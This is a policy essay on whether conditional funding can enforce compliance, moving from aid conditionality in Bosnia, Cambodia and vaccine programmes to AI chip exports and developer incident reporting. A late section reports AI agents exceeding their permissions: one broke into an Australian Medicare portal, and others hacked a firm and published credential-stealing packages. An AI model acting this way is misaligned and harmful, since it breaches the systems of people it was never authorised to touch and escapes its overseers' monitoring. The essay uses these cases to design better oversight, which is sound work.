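The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended the war in Bosnia by joining two largely self-governing territories in one state. One was a Federation of Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, and the other was Republika Srpska, run by Bosnian Serbs. Donors soon announced that aid would depend on carrying out the agreement, including cooperation with the international tribunal in The Hague that was trying war criminals. *Aid Conditionality as a Tool for Peacebuilding* (Boyce, 2002) describes what donors did in practice. Many of the breaches of the agreement it describes were easy to see.

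In September 1996 voters elected Momcilo Krajisnik as the Serb member of Bosnia's three-person presidency. He said he would not attend the swearing-in ceremony in Sarajevo, which threatened the new state at its start. Carl Bildt, the High Representative, who oversaw the peace agreement for foreign governments, sent his deputy to the Bosnian Serb leaders' headquarters. Officials from the European Union, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development went with him, as did an envoy of the American president. They warned that Republika Srpska would get no reconstruction aid unless Krajisnik attended. Four days later he attended the ceremony, which could be confirmed without an inspector.

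The donors were similarly successful with Croatia in 1997. The United States led a move to block World Bank and IMF loans until the Croatian government handed over ten Bosnian Croats suspected of war crimes, and the government complied. Anyone could see whether the men had arrived in The Hague. But the lenders did not have to decide whom to demand, because an independent tribunal had already done the hardest part of the judging by indicting the suspects.

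In other cases the terms were equally clear but the donors did not act together. The European Union, which was administering the divided city of Mostar, refused to repair the city's two main hydroelectric stations until Croats and Bosniacs agreed to share the power. Before they could agree, the World Bank made a separate deal with the Bosniacs to repair one of the stations. The Croats then repaired the other, leaving Mostar with an electricity grid divided along ethnic lines. In February 1998 a conference made aid to Sarajevo's officials conditional on their meeting targets for the return of minority residents. The city missed the targets and the United States suspended about 5 million dollars, but other donors kept paying. Nobody disputed that the city had missed its targets, so there was no need for an independent verifier to confirm it.

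Bildt noticed a different fault at the end of the first year, when 98 per cent of reconstruction aid had gone to the Federation because the Serb leadership was obstructing the agreement. The Federation, he said, was "convinced money will flow to it no matter what", while Republika Srpska expected nothing whatever it did. In the rule for false alarms, (p − f) × (R + L) ≥ G, p is the chance of losing the aid after a breach and f is the chance of losing it without one. Both were close to zero for the Federation and close to one for Republika Srpska. The difference p − f was therefore close to zero for each side, so even a very large sum could have given them little incentive to comply.

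The Serb leadership eventually split. In mid-1997 the president of Republika Srpska, Biljana Plavsic, broke with the hardliners, and over the following years her territory's share of reconstruction aid rose to 27 per cent, close to what donors had originally planned. Boyce thinks the denial of aid was one of her reasons. Another was military pressure, since the Federation and Croatia surrounded the region that supported her and the Federation's army was receiving military aid. He also points to the foreign forces that were arresting suspected war criminals and seizing television transmitters and police stations that the hardliners controlled. He concludes that aid and force strengthened each other, because the threat of force made refusing the aid less attractive. This seems to conflict with Matanock and Lichtenheld's finding that force was unnecessary, although their finding is an average,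 which a single exception doesn't disprove.

### Who told the donors what was happening

The UN refugee agency ran a programme in Bosnia that rewarded towns for taking back minority residents who had fled during the war. Before a town could become an "Open City", its officials had to declare publicly that minorities could return. If people returned, the agency paid for rebuilding that benefited both the returnees and the majority. It adapted its other terms to each town. One town might have to process the paperwork returning people's apartments, while another might have to let minority children enrol in school or take down posters that incited ethnic hatred. The agency could withdraw the status from towns that broke their commitments.

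The agency both held the reward and decided who had earned it, so the programme tests how well a funder can check compliance itself. The terms were specific, and staff could observe whether a town met them. Even so, a 1999 evaluation that Boyce cites found that towns had received rewards for promises and stated intentions rather than results. He attributes the programme's flaws partly to weak enforcement. Some of the towns that took part were also not the ones displaced people most wanted to return to, which suggests that some rewards went to places where complying was easy.

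Donors with less presence on the ground relied more on information from others. The World Bank avoided explicit conditions on individual towns, but it consulted the High Representative's office, which could warn it if residents were blowing up the houses of returning refugees. In January 1998 the Bank announced a loan of 17 million dollars for Republika Srpska, about 15 per cent of it for areas that hardline nationalists controlled. After protests from human rights groups and American legislators, it excluded the town of Foca, where indicted war criminals still lived freely. A year earlier, the campaign group Human Rights Watch had reported that British aid in the town of Prijedor was strengthening local politicians who had directed ethnic cleansing. In both towns the warning came from people who neither received nor provided the aid, and who did some of an independent verifier's work without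 an official mandate or a right of access.

The same happened in Cambodia. The 1991 peace agreement failed to end the fighting because the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had ruled the country in the 1970s, abandoned it. The Khmer Rouge paid for its war by selling timber through partners in the Thai military. Global Witness, a London organisation that investigates links between natural resources and human rights abuses, documented the trade and lobbied donors to stop it. Donors gave the Khmer Rouge no aid that they could withdraw, but they did give aid to Thailand. The American Congress threatened to end military aid to Thailand, and later all aid, and the IMF cancelled part of a loan. Thailand then moved to close the border to the timber trade. Boyce reports that this contributed significantly to the collapse of the Khmer Rouge.

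### Boyce's prerequisites

Boyce concludes from cases like these that aid conditions can help bring peace only if three prerequisites are met. The country needs leaders with enough authority and legitimacy to make a bargain and carry it out. Donors must put peace ahead of their commercial and political interests. The aid must be large enough to give leaders a real incentive. None of these prerequisites is about detecting breaches, perhaps because the breaches in his cases were often open or campaigners had already exposed them. A funder dealing with secret violations would also need a way to detect them.

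The same offer can work in one country and fail in another because the recipient needs the authority to carry out its promises. Conditions may be least feasible where a war has left no government able to bargain for its territory, although donors can still try to deal with towns or districts. A national leader may also make a promise in good faith, only for local commanders to refuse to carry it out. The donor must then decide whether to punish a government for conduct it could not prevent. The chip supplier might face the same decision over a training run by a company that had deceived the recipient.

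Leaders with a private income from timber, oil or diamonds can ignore donors that poorer leaders would have to obey. In Cambodia, the IMF repeatedly delayed and froze its loans, and finally suspended them, because illegal logging was keeping large sums out of the government's budget. The IMF estimated the lost revenue at well over 100 million dollars in a year. Other donors said they supported the IMF but did not cut their own aid, partly to protect their companies' contracts. In mid-1997 the coalition government collapsed in fighting between its two parties. According to Global Witness, logging revenue was the main source of funding for what it called a coup.

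Donors also cannot threaten to withdraw everything they give. Boyce reports that most writers agree conditions should not apply to humanitarian aid, because stopping it would punish vulnerable people for their leaders' actions. It might also achieve little, since the leaders may not care very much. He suggests attaching conditions first to the aid that leaders value most and that people in danger need least. In the model of rewards, R therefore includes only the aid that the people who decide whether to breach the agreement would mind losing, which is much less than a country's total aid.

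### What conditions did to the parties

The wider literature is divided on whether peace conditionality works. Herbert (2020), in *Lessons from the use of aid conditionality in peace processes*, reviewed this literature for Britain's development ministry and found that much less had been published since the late 2000s. One study in the review concludes that conditions can encourage peace talks and ceasefires but are poor tools for bringing about a settlement or stopping rebels from preying on civilians. Another concludes that conditions should in theory make peace more attractive, but in practice seem to have been ineffective and sometimes made conflicts worse. These studies draw mostly on individual cases and cover every stage of a peace process, while Matanock and Lichtenheld looked only at whether war resumed. The findings may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

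Herbert warns that groups may feign commitment to get the benefits. A rebel movement can attend talks for the money, and a donor can't easily tell from its attendance that it doesn't intend to settle. Governments can do something similar after a deal. When donors renewed their aid to Cambodia in 1999 and pressed for action on illegal logging, the government launched a crackdown, but Boyce reports that it fell mainly on small loggers and unruly political clients, while the most important timber companies largely escaped. If the aid had been conditional only on a crackdown taking place, the money would have been released. In such cases, a verifier is useful only if the terms require the result the donor wants.

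Many armed groups also cannot legally or practically receive aid. Mozambique's trust fund and the pressure on Thailand show two ways around this problem, but the first requires rebels willing to become a political party, and the second requires a neighbouring country that values its relations with donors. Rewards can also split a movement when some factions accept an offer that others reject. Herbert notes that researchers know little about how rebel groups respond to conditional aid and use it for their own ends.

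In the Palestinian territories, aid conditions may have done serious harm. Herbert cites a 2008 study by Rex Brynen, which found that donors had applied conditions sporadically and inconsistently. The study concluded that this had contributed to an outbreak of conflict, undermined the plan for a two-state settlement and greatly reduced Palestinians' living standards. The conflict had many other causes, so aid's contribution is hard to isolate. Still, inconsistency should weaken any incentive, because people who can't predict which actions will cost them money have little reason to change their behavior. They may also come to see the donor as an opponent.

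### Paying for peacekeepers to be let in

A UN mission usually needs the consent of the parties it will watch, and money can help obtain it. Karreth, Passmore and Tir (2021), in *The Role of Foreign Aid in Procuring and Sustaining Civil War Party Consent to Peacekeeping*, analysed up to 163 civil conflicts between 1947 and 2011. They found that warring parties were more likely to give a mission unrestricted consent when they had credible prospects of future aid. A government that admits peacekeepers gives up some control over its territory and perhaps the chance of a military victory, and the expected aid helps make up for both. The result is a statistical association from a draft paper, and the prospect of aid is not a formal condition. But it agrees with the nuclear cases, in which rewards often secured access for inspectors.

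A government's consent can also weaken after a mission arrives. In 2007 Chad accepted a UN mission with an authorised strength of more than 6,000, wrongly expecting it to help against the rebels. When it did not, the government turned hostile, and the mission had left by the end of 2010. Karreth and colleagues write that governments more often obstruct missions in small ways, such as delaying visas for senior staff or blocking supplies. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, President Joseph Kabila saw the UN mission as an obstacle once he had won the 2006 election. His government increasingly used violence against civilians, but the UN hesitated to challenge him for fear that he would sideline or expel the mission. A verifier that needs permission to stay from the party it monitors may therefore withhold criticism. Aid from outside donors can give that party a reason to let the verifier stay.

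## Can funders rely on recipients' own reports of compliance?

The refugee agency that rewarded Bosnian towns had staff nearby who could see whether anyone had returned. Many funders have no staff nearby and depend on the recipient's own reports. Self-certification costs little and exposes few secrets, which makes it an obvious candidate for AI agreements. But it gives the recipient a reason to report good results whether or not it has achieved them, as a vaccination programme of the 2000s showed.

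### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi is an alliance of governments, UN agencies and private donors that pays for vaccines in poor countries. One of its programmes invested in a country's immunisation services for three years. Gavi says it then paid the country 20 dollars for each additional child who got three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Health ministries counted these children, mostly by adding up clinics' reports.

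Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared the official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask about each child's vaccinations. They used the surveys to estimate coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for trends common to all of them, they found that being in the payment programme significantly widened the gap between a country's official and surveyed coverage.

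By 2006 the 51 countries in the programme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The estimate from surveys was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range that Lim and colleagues put at 5.7 to 9.2 million. Even if the true number was at the top of that range, the reports were about 50 per cent too high. GAVI had paid 290 million dollars, but payments based on the survey estimate would have totalled about 150 million. It spent about 39 dollars per additional child in the survey estimate, nearly twice the advertised price.

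The errors varied a lot between countries. Six countries reported about four times the increase that the surveys showed, and another ten reported more than double. In Mali and Niger, official coverage was almost 100 per cent, while surveys put it closer to 50. But eight countries reported too small an increase and claimed less than they had earned, which suggests that poor record-keeping explains part of the gap. The study doesn't show that ministries lied. A nurse may have recorded doses she meant to give, or an official may have relied on an old census. Official figures had also exceeded surveyed ones during an earlier campaign for universal immunisation. GAVI's payments made overcounting profitable and gave ministries little reason to look for it.

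GAVI's auditors did visit a sample of clinics and compare the doses in their registers with the numbers the ministry had received. This kind of audit can find arithmetic errors, but somebody has to visit the children listed in the registers to find out whether they received their vaccines.

The payments may still have done a lot of good. Because of the doubts about official figures, *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis with household surveys. It estimated that in eligible countries, vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose by about 8 percentage points and measles vaccination by about 11, while the share of children with no vaccinations fell by about 5 percentage points. A health funder might reasonably accept some overpayment for gains like these. Self-reporting is much riskier for a funder that wants to prevent a single dangerous training run,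 because one false report could hide that run.

### Forests that anyone can measure

In 2008 Norway pledged up to a billion dollars to the Amazon Fund, which Brazil had set up to collect donations in return for reducing deforestation. Brazil's national development bank manages the fund and spends the money on forest projects. The country's space research institute, INPE, uses satellite images to measure deforestation in the Amazon each year.

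The fund's formula subtracts the current year's deforestation from the average over an earlier ten-year period, converts the difference into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and values each tonne at 5 dollars. The first reference average was about 19,500 square kilometres a year. In 2010 Brazil lost about 7,000, which was 12,500 square kilometres, or 1.25 million hectares, below the average. At 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, or about 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the avoided emissions came to roughly 459 million tonnes, worth 2.3 billion dollars. The fund could accept donations up to this amount for that year's result, but donors gave far less.

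INPE belongs to the Brazilian government, so the recipient again produces the numbers. In this case, though, INPE publishes its maps, and researchers and campaign groups can make their own estimates from free satellite images. A committee of scientists also checked the fund's conversion of hectares into carbon. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro called INPE's deforestation data false and then dismissed its director. That November the institute still reported the largest annual forest loss in more than a decade. Even if the government had suppressed the figure, foreign scientists could have produced a similar one.

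When an outcome is visible, a false report is nearly useless because the funder can find the truth without the recipient's help. The funder also has more time to check. Cleared forest, for example, stays visible for months or years, so a check next year will work almost as well as one today. A vaccination survey becomes less reliable with delay because families lose vaccination cards and parents forget which injections their children received.

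The satellites miss some damage because INPE's annual survey excludes clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares and is designed to measure complete clearance rather than the gradual thinning of a forest. Satellite images also don't show why deforestation fell. Brazil strengthened its policing of the forest, but prices for beef and soy also affect how much land farmers clear, so Norway may have paid for some reductions that would have happened anyway. This problem is less serious for an AI agreement that sets a limit, because the funder mainly needs to know whether the recipient stayed below it. A large data centre is about as easy to see as a cleared forest, but a safety test on an unreleased model, like a vaccination, is hard to observe from outside.

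### Broadband money and state AI laws

One American funding condition already rewards states for regulating AI less, and the government can check compliance by reading public laws. The federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme has 42.45 billion dollars for extending broadband internet, of which about 21 billion will remain after the states have paid for their first round of networks. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs the programme, to declare states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the remaining money, as far as federal law allows.

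A state's laws are public, so a state could not hide a breach. But NTIA still has to decide which laws are onerous, and it has been slow to do so. It missed a deadline in March 2026, when its chief of staff said the restriction would target "a handful of states", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). A September notice opened some of the money for new networks but left the question of AI laws to later guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). On 30 September states were still waiting for guidance on the other uses of the money, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

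The funding threat was still undefined when it began to affect legislation. Missouri had $900 million at stake, and its lawmakers hesitated over a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by AI. Louisiana representatives withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) links both cases to the money, although pressure from the president and the governor might have been enough on its own in Louisiana.

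These lawmakers could not know whether NTIA would have objected to their bills. A vague condition can therefore deter conduct that the funder would have allowed, much as false alarms penalise honest recipients. Vagueness might suit a funder that wanted states to drop as many AI bills as possible, but one that wanted AI developers to take specific precautions would do better to list them.

A condition that is easy to check can still be open to legal challenge. House Democrats told NTIA in March that withholding money over AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful", because Congress had already appropriated it. California raised a similar dispute over other terms of the same programme. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state accepted its broadband funding in November 2026 but said it still wanted to enforce its own rules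 on net neutrality and on companies that must offer service to everyone.

### Contractors that certify themselves

From the end of 2017, the Pentagon required defence contractors that stored sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, to follow a security standard with 110 requirements. It mostly relied on the contractors' own reports that they complied. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply basic protections, such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login.

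The Pentagon first asked for more detailed self-reports. From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the standard on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the result. The Pentagon also developed a system of outside assessment, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Firms with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Many firms with more sensitive information need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, and government assessors examine a small group with the most sensitive work. Under the rules, private certification becomes a general condition of the middle group's new contracts from 10 November 2026.

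The Pentagon estimated that nearly two-thirds of the firms covered would need only the basic self-assessment and about a third would need a private assessor. The assessors are independent of the Pentagon, but the contractors choose and pay them, which gives assessors a commercial reason to be lenient. The accreditation rules are meant to limit this, for example by barring assessors from certifying firms they have recently advised. Even a strict assessor examines a firm's systems only once every three years. In the years between, a senior official of the firm affirms that it still complies.

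The Pentagon added these assessors even though false certification could already be very expensive. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf. If the case succeeds, that person usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money if the government took over the case, or 25 to 30 per cent if it did not.

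The multiplied damages can deter fraud even when some of it goes undetected. Suppose a contractor saves 10 units by neglecting security, the government loses the same amount, and the contractor pays triple damages of 30 if caught. In the one-period rule, p × (R + L) ≥ G, the gain G is 10 and the penalty L is 30, so a detection probability of one-third is enough even if the contractor loses no future business. If it would also lose contracts worth 20, one-fifth is enough. Real penalties are less predictable, partly because most cases end in settlements for less than triple damages. The government's loss is also hard to estimate when a contractor has left data unprotected but nobody is known to have stolen it.

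The Justice Department's settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how a self-reported score can go wrong. In January 2021 the company gave itself 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142, but the funder did not learn of this until an insider sued. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

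In another case, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne sued the company, accusing it of misrepresenting its compliance. The Justice Department declined to take over the lawsuit, so he pursued it himself. The company settled for 9 million dollars in 2022, after the trial had begun, and he received 2.61 million. Lawsuits by other former employees led to settlements of 1.25 million dollars with Pennsylvania State University in 2024 and 8.4 million with Raytheon and related companies in 2025. Companies generally settle such cases without admitting liability, and we can't tell from the public cases how many false certifications went unreported.

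The Act lets a funder do without a permanent inspector in each company, because every employee who understands the rules is a possible informant. But it depends on courts to force companies to hand over records, hear their defence, decide what ambiguous requirements meant, collect the money and compensate employees dismissed for reporting fraud. Insiders who expose a rival government's breach of an agreement have no comparable court.

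A funder that overlooks breaches to preserve good relations may also weaken its case if it later sues. The Supreme Court ruled in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a misstatement violates the Act only if it was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. If the government knows that a contractor is breaking a requirement and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

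### What a developer does not know

Governments could use the same method with AI developers that sell to them or receive public loans. A contract might require the developer to certify that it has secured its models, tested them in a particular way and reported any serious incidents. The developer could then be liable under the False Claims Act if it knowingly certified something false. Voluntary accords, which involve no federal payment, would not by themselves create this liability. The terms would also have to be precise enough for an employee to tell whether the company had met them, for example by naming a test and the version of the model to be tested. A promise to test "adequately" would be open to legal dispute.

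But even an honest developer can report only what it knows. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) working inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.

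The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing its training incidents, which it began doing because its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology firm. If a funder had asked OpenAI in July to certify that its agents had not entered any government's systems without permission, the company could have signed in good faith and been wrong.

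The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Satellites and a power meter would not have helped a funder detect it.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to disclose it. A funder can shorten the second delay by making prompt disclosure a condition of payment. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner. The company's email of 10 September went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after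 the email arrived. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Only better monitoring can shorten the first delay. OpenAI said it had begun to watch models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI was also spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records with some 7,000 chips. It had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Its competitor Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such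 intrusion into Australian government systems. A funder cannot tell from that statement alone how many intrusions the review would have caught.

### Rewards that discourage looking

Conditional funding could make this ignorance worse. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of a serious incident each year. If it pays 1 unit for good monitoring, it finds 80 per cent of incidents and reports them. Outsiders discover 10 per cent of those it does not find. The reward is worth 50 units, and the funder withdraws it after any incident it hears about. With monitoring, the chance of losing the reward is 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 24.6 per cent, so the developer expects to lose 12.3 units on top of the cost of monitoring. Without monitoring, it finds none, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent, and the expected loss is 1.5 units. The developer does better without monitoring, and a larger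 reward increases the difference.

If the funder instead withdraws the reward only for incidents that the developer failed to report, monitoring reduces the expected loss to 0.3. With the cost of monitoring, the total is 1.3, slightly less than the 1.5 the developer expects to lose without monitoring. These numbers are invented. The advantage is small because outsiders find so few incidents on their own, and with a reward below about 42, the developer would still choose not to monitor. A funder would therefore do better to make adequate monitoring a separate condition, which it can enforce before any incident happens.

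The law can treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor acts "knowingly" if it deliberately avoids the truth or recklessly disregards it, so it can't escape liability by refusing to look. It isn't liable for an innocent mistake or ordinary carelessness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they gain nothing from wilful blindness. It notes that under the state's current law, a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing the risks of its internal models less thoroughly.

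Reporting laws also leave out some incidents that developers know about. Three of the four categories of incident in California's law require that physical harm has already occurred, so an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company may not count. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, within two days in the most severe cases. But LawAI notes that the law's definition of a serious incident was written for finished products and seems to cover damage to physical property rather than most hacking. The European Commission has a broader but non-binding interpretation. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to European regulators but did not report that in May its agents had flooded a public software library with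 hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

LawAI suggests protecting developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do for those who report safety problems. A funder could adopt a similar rule, but complete protection would let a developer keep its reward after repeated failures as long as it reported each one. As a compromise, the funder could continue payments after a prompt report, provided the developer fixes the fault by a set date.

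The funder would still need some evidence that the developer's monitoring works. It could hire an outside assessor to stage harmless intrusions without warning, such as having a test agent enter a dummy government website. If the developer noticed and reported 18 of 20, the funder could roughly estimate how many similar incidents the developer's reports leave out. The estimate would probably be too optimistic for an agent that was trying to hide what it did. The assessor would also need access to the developer's internal systems, and the developer would have to keep the timing of tests secret from its monitoring staff.

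## Will the funder stop paying after a breach, and keep paying without one?

Even with honest reports and good satellites, a funder may break its promises by paying after a breach or by refusing to pay a recipient that complied. Withholding the reward can't undo a breach and may hurt people or companies the funder cares about. Paying a recipient that has already complied, perhaps by destroying something it can't easily rebuild, costs the funder money and may seem to gain it nothing. Writing the promises into an agreement doesn't remove these temptations, because no court can force a sovereign government to keep its word.

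The one-period rule for rewards can allow for both risks. Let q be the probability that the funder withholds the reward after it detects a breach, and w the probability that it withholds the reward when it has detected none. If the recipient faces no other penalty, complying is at least as good as cheating when

p × (q − w) × R ≥ G.

In the earlier example, cheating brought a gain of 10, and a funder that detected half of all breaches needed a reward of 20. If the funder punishes only 30 per cent of the breaches it detects, and stops paying compliant recipients 20 per cent of the time, it needs a reward of 200. Even with perfect detection, it would need 100. An independent verifier therefore can't make an agreement work if the funder's payments hardly depend on the verifier's findings, although a published finding might embarrass the funder into acting.

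### Donors that cannot bear to stop

The economist James Buchanan called one version of this problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A helper wants the person in need to make an effort too, but that person knows the helper would help anyway.

Suppose a donor offers aid to a government on condition that the government reforms its health service. The aid is worth 5 to the government, and the reform would lose it support worth 3. The donor values aid to a reformed health service at 6, aid to an unreformed one at 2, since some patients would still benefit, and keeping the money at 0. If the government believed that the donor would withhold the aid, it would reform and gain 2. But it can see that the donor would still prefer giving the aid to keeping the money, so it refuses to reform, receives the aid anyway and gains 5.

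Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* applies this reasoning to aid in general. Donors respond partly to the needs of the poor, so governments that expect this have little incentive to reduce those needs. His preliminary statistical work supported the prediction.

Donors can have less generous reasons to keep paying. Berlinschi (2014) mentions that a lender may fear that a country without new money will be unable to repay its old debts. An aid agency may also have to spend its budget before the year ends. Taxpayers and beneficiaries are badly placed to object because they live in different countries. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, argues that this separation blocks the usual feedback about performance, so nobody is really accountable for the results.

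A donor that expects to deal with the same government for years has more reason to be strict. In the example, refusing aid once leaves the donor worse off by 2. If that persuades the government to reform, the donor gains an extra 4 in every later year. But the government has to believe that the donor will be equally strict next year, which is doubtful if an election or a famine could change the donor's mind. A supplier of AI chips has less reason for pity than a supplier of medicine, at least until hospitals depend on the chips.

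### What the big lenders did

The World Bank's record seems to confirm the dilemma. According to Berlinschi, the Bank almost never cancels programmes, even when non-compliance is obvious. The economist Paul Collier's best-known example is Kenya, which received Bank funding for the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years.

But cancellation is a poor measure of enforcement, because a lender can delay or reduce payments without cancelling anything. The IMF normally pays out its loans in instalments after reviewing a government's performance, and its board can waive a missed condition. Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano, two IMF economists, found that in more than a third of the Fund's loan arrangements between 1973 and 1997, the borrower received less than half of the money originally agreed. Some of these governments stopped drawing money because they no longer needed it, so the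 figure overstates how often the Fund punished a breach. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that lenders always pay. Joseph Wright and Matthew Winters, who reviewed research on the politics of aid, also report that donors often enforce their conditions.

How strictly lenders enforce their terms depends partly on the borrower's political allies. Randall Stone studied IMF lending in Africa in the 1990s and found that the Fund was more lenient with countries that had influence with the United States, Britain or France. Christopher Kilby found that the World Bank's payments for economic reform depended much less on a country's economic performance if the country was aligned with the United States. In the rule above, q is therefore lower for an ally. A chip supplier might act quickly against a state it already distrusts but find excuses for a military partner that had trained the same forbidden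 model.

Politics can also stop payments to a recipient that has done nothing wrong, as Iran found when the United States left the nuclear deal. In March 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency. The administration said the programmes did not serve the national interest, so recipients could not have prevented this by keeping to their terms. A recipient that has seen this happen will discount any reward that a later government would have to pay.

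### Money from somewhere else

Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list competition among donors as one of four main constraints on conditional aid, along with weak threats of sanctions, the cost of monitoring, and recipients' ability to evade the terms. In 2004, while the IMF was pressing Angola to account for its oil revenue, China's Export-Import Bank lent the country $2 billion, secured on oil. The loan's terms concerned repayment, and it was easier for Angola to offer oil than to disclose its accounts.

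A rival funder reduces what the recipient has to lose from a breach. If the original reward is worth 40 and the rival would replace it with something worth 30, the recipient risks losing only 10, even if the original funder carries out its threat to withhold the money. The original funder may also be less willing to do so, since withholding the money would give its rival more influence. Funders can avoid this by agreeing on common terms, but each would then be tempted to depart from them, as the World Bank did in Mostar.

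China has an alternative to American chips. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the domestic market when the first licensed American ones arrived. American exporters use this as an argument against restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that keeping Nvidia out of China would give its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He may be right, but he would profit from the sales.

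### A government that earns from the sale

Villanger (2003), in *Company influence on foreign aid disbursment*, asks whether conditions are credible when donors have mixed motives, and Boyce found that donors in Cambodia protected their companies' contracts. The American government has a more direct financial interest in AI chips, because it collects money itself when companies sell them to China. It loses that money if it stops the sales, whereas an aid donor saves money when it stops paying.

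In 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips in return for export licences. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* reports critics' warnings that this could undermine the security case for export controls and make it harder to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. That December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, and raised the share to 25 per cent. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* quotes him as saying the payment would "benefit American taxpayers".

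The current payment is legally an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China first enter the United States, where independent laboratories must test them. Since 15 January 2026 the government has charged a 25 per cent duty on them. The presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres and various other domestic uses. It also denies importers the refund they can often claim when they re-export goods. The chips probably go through the United States because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

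Chinese buyers must also follow screening procedures, and shipments to China are capped at half the quantity that goes to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If the government finds that a buyer has broken the terms and stops the sales, it gives up the duty on all the chips that the buyer would have bought.

That sum is too small to matter much to the Treasury. Nvidia sold China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips and related products in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25 per cent duty on all of it would raise 600 million dollars, about 0.05 per cent of the federal government's quarterly revenue. Officials also approved far fewer chips than they would have if they had wanted only revenue. By 11 May they had licensed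 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought.

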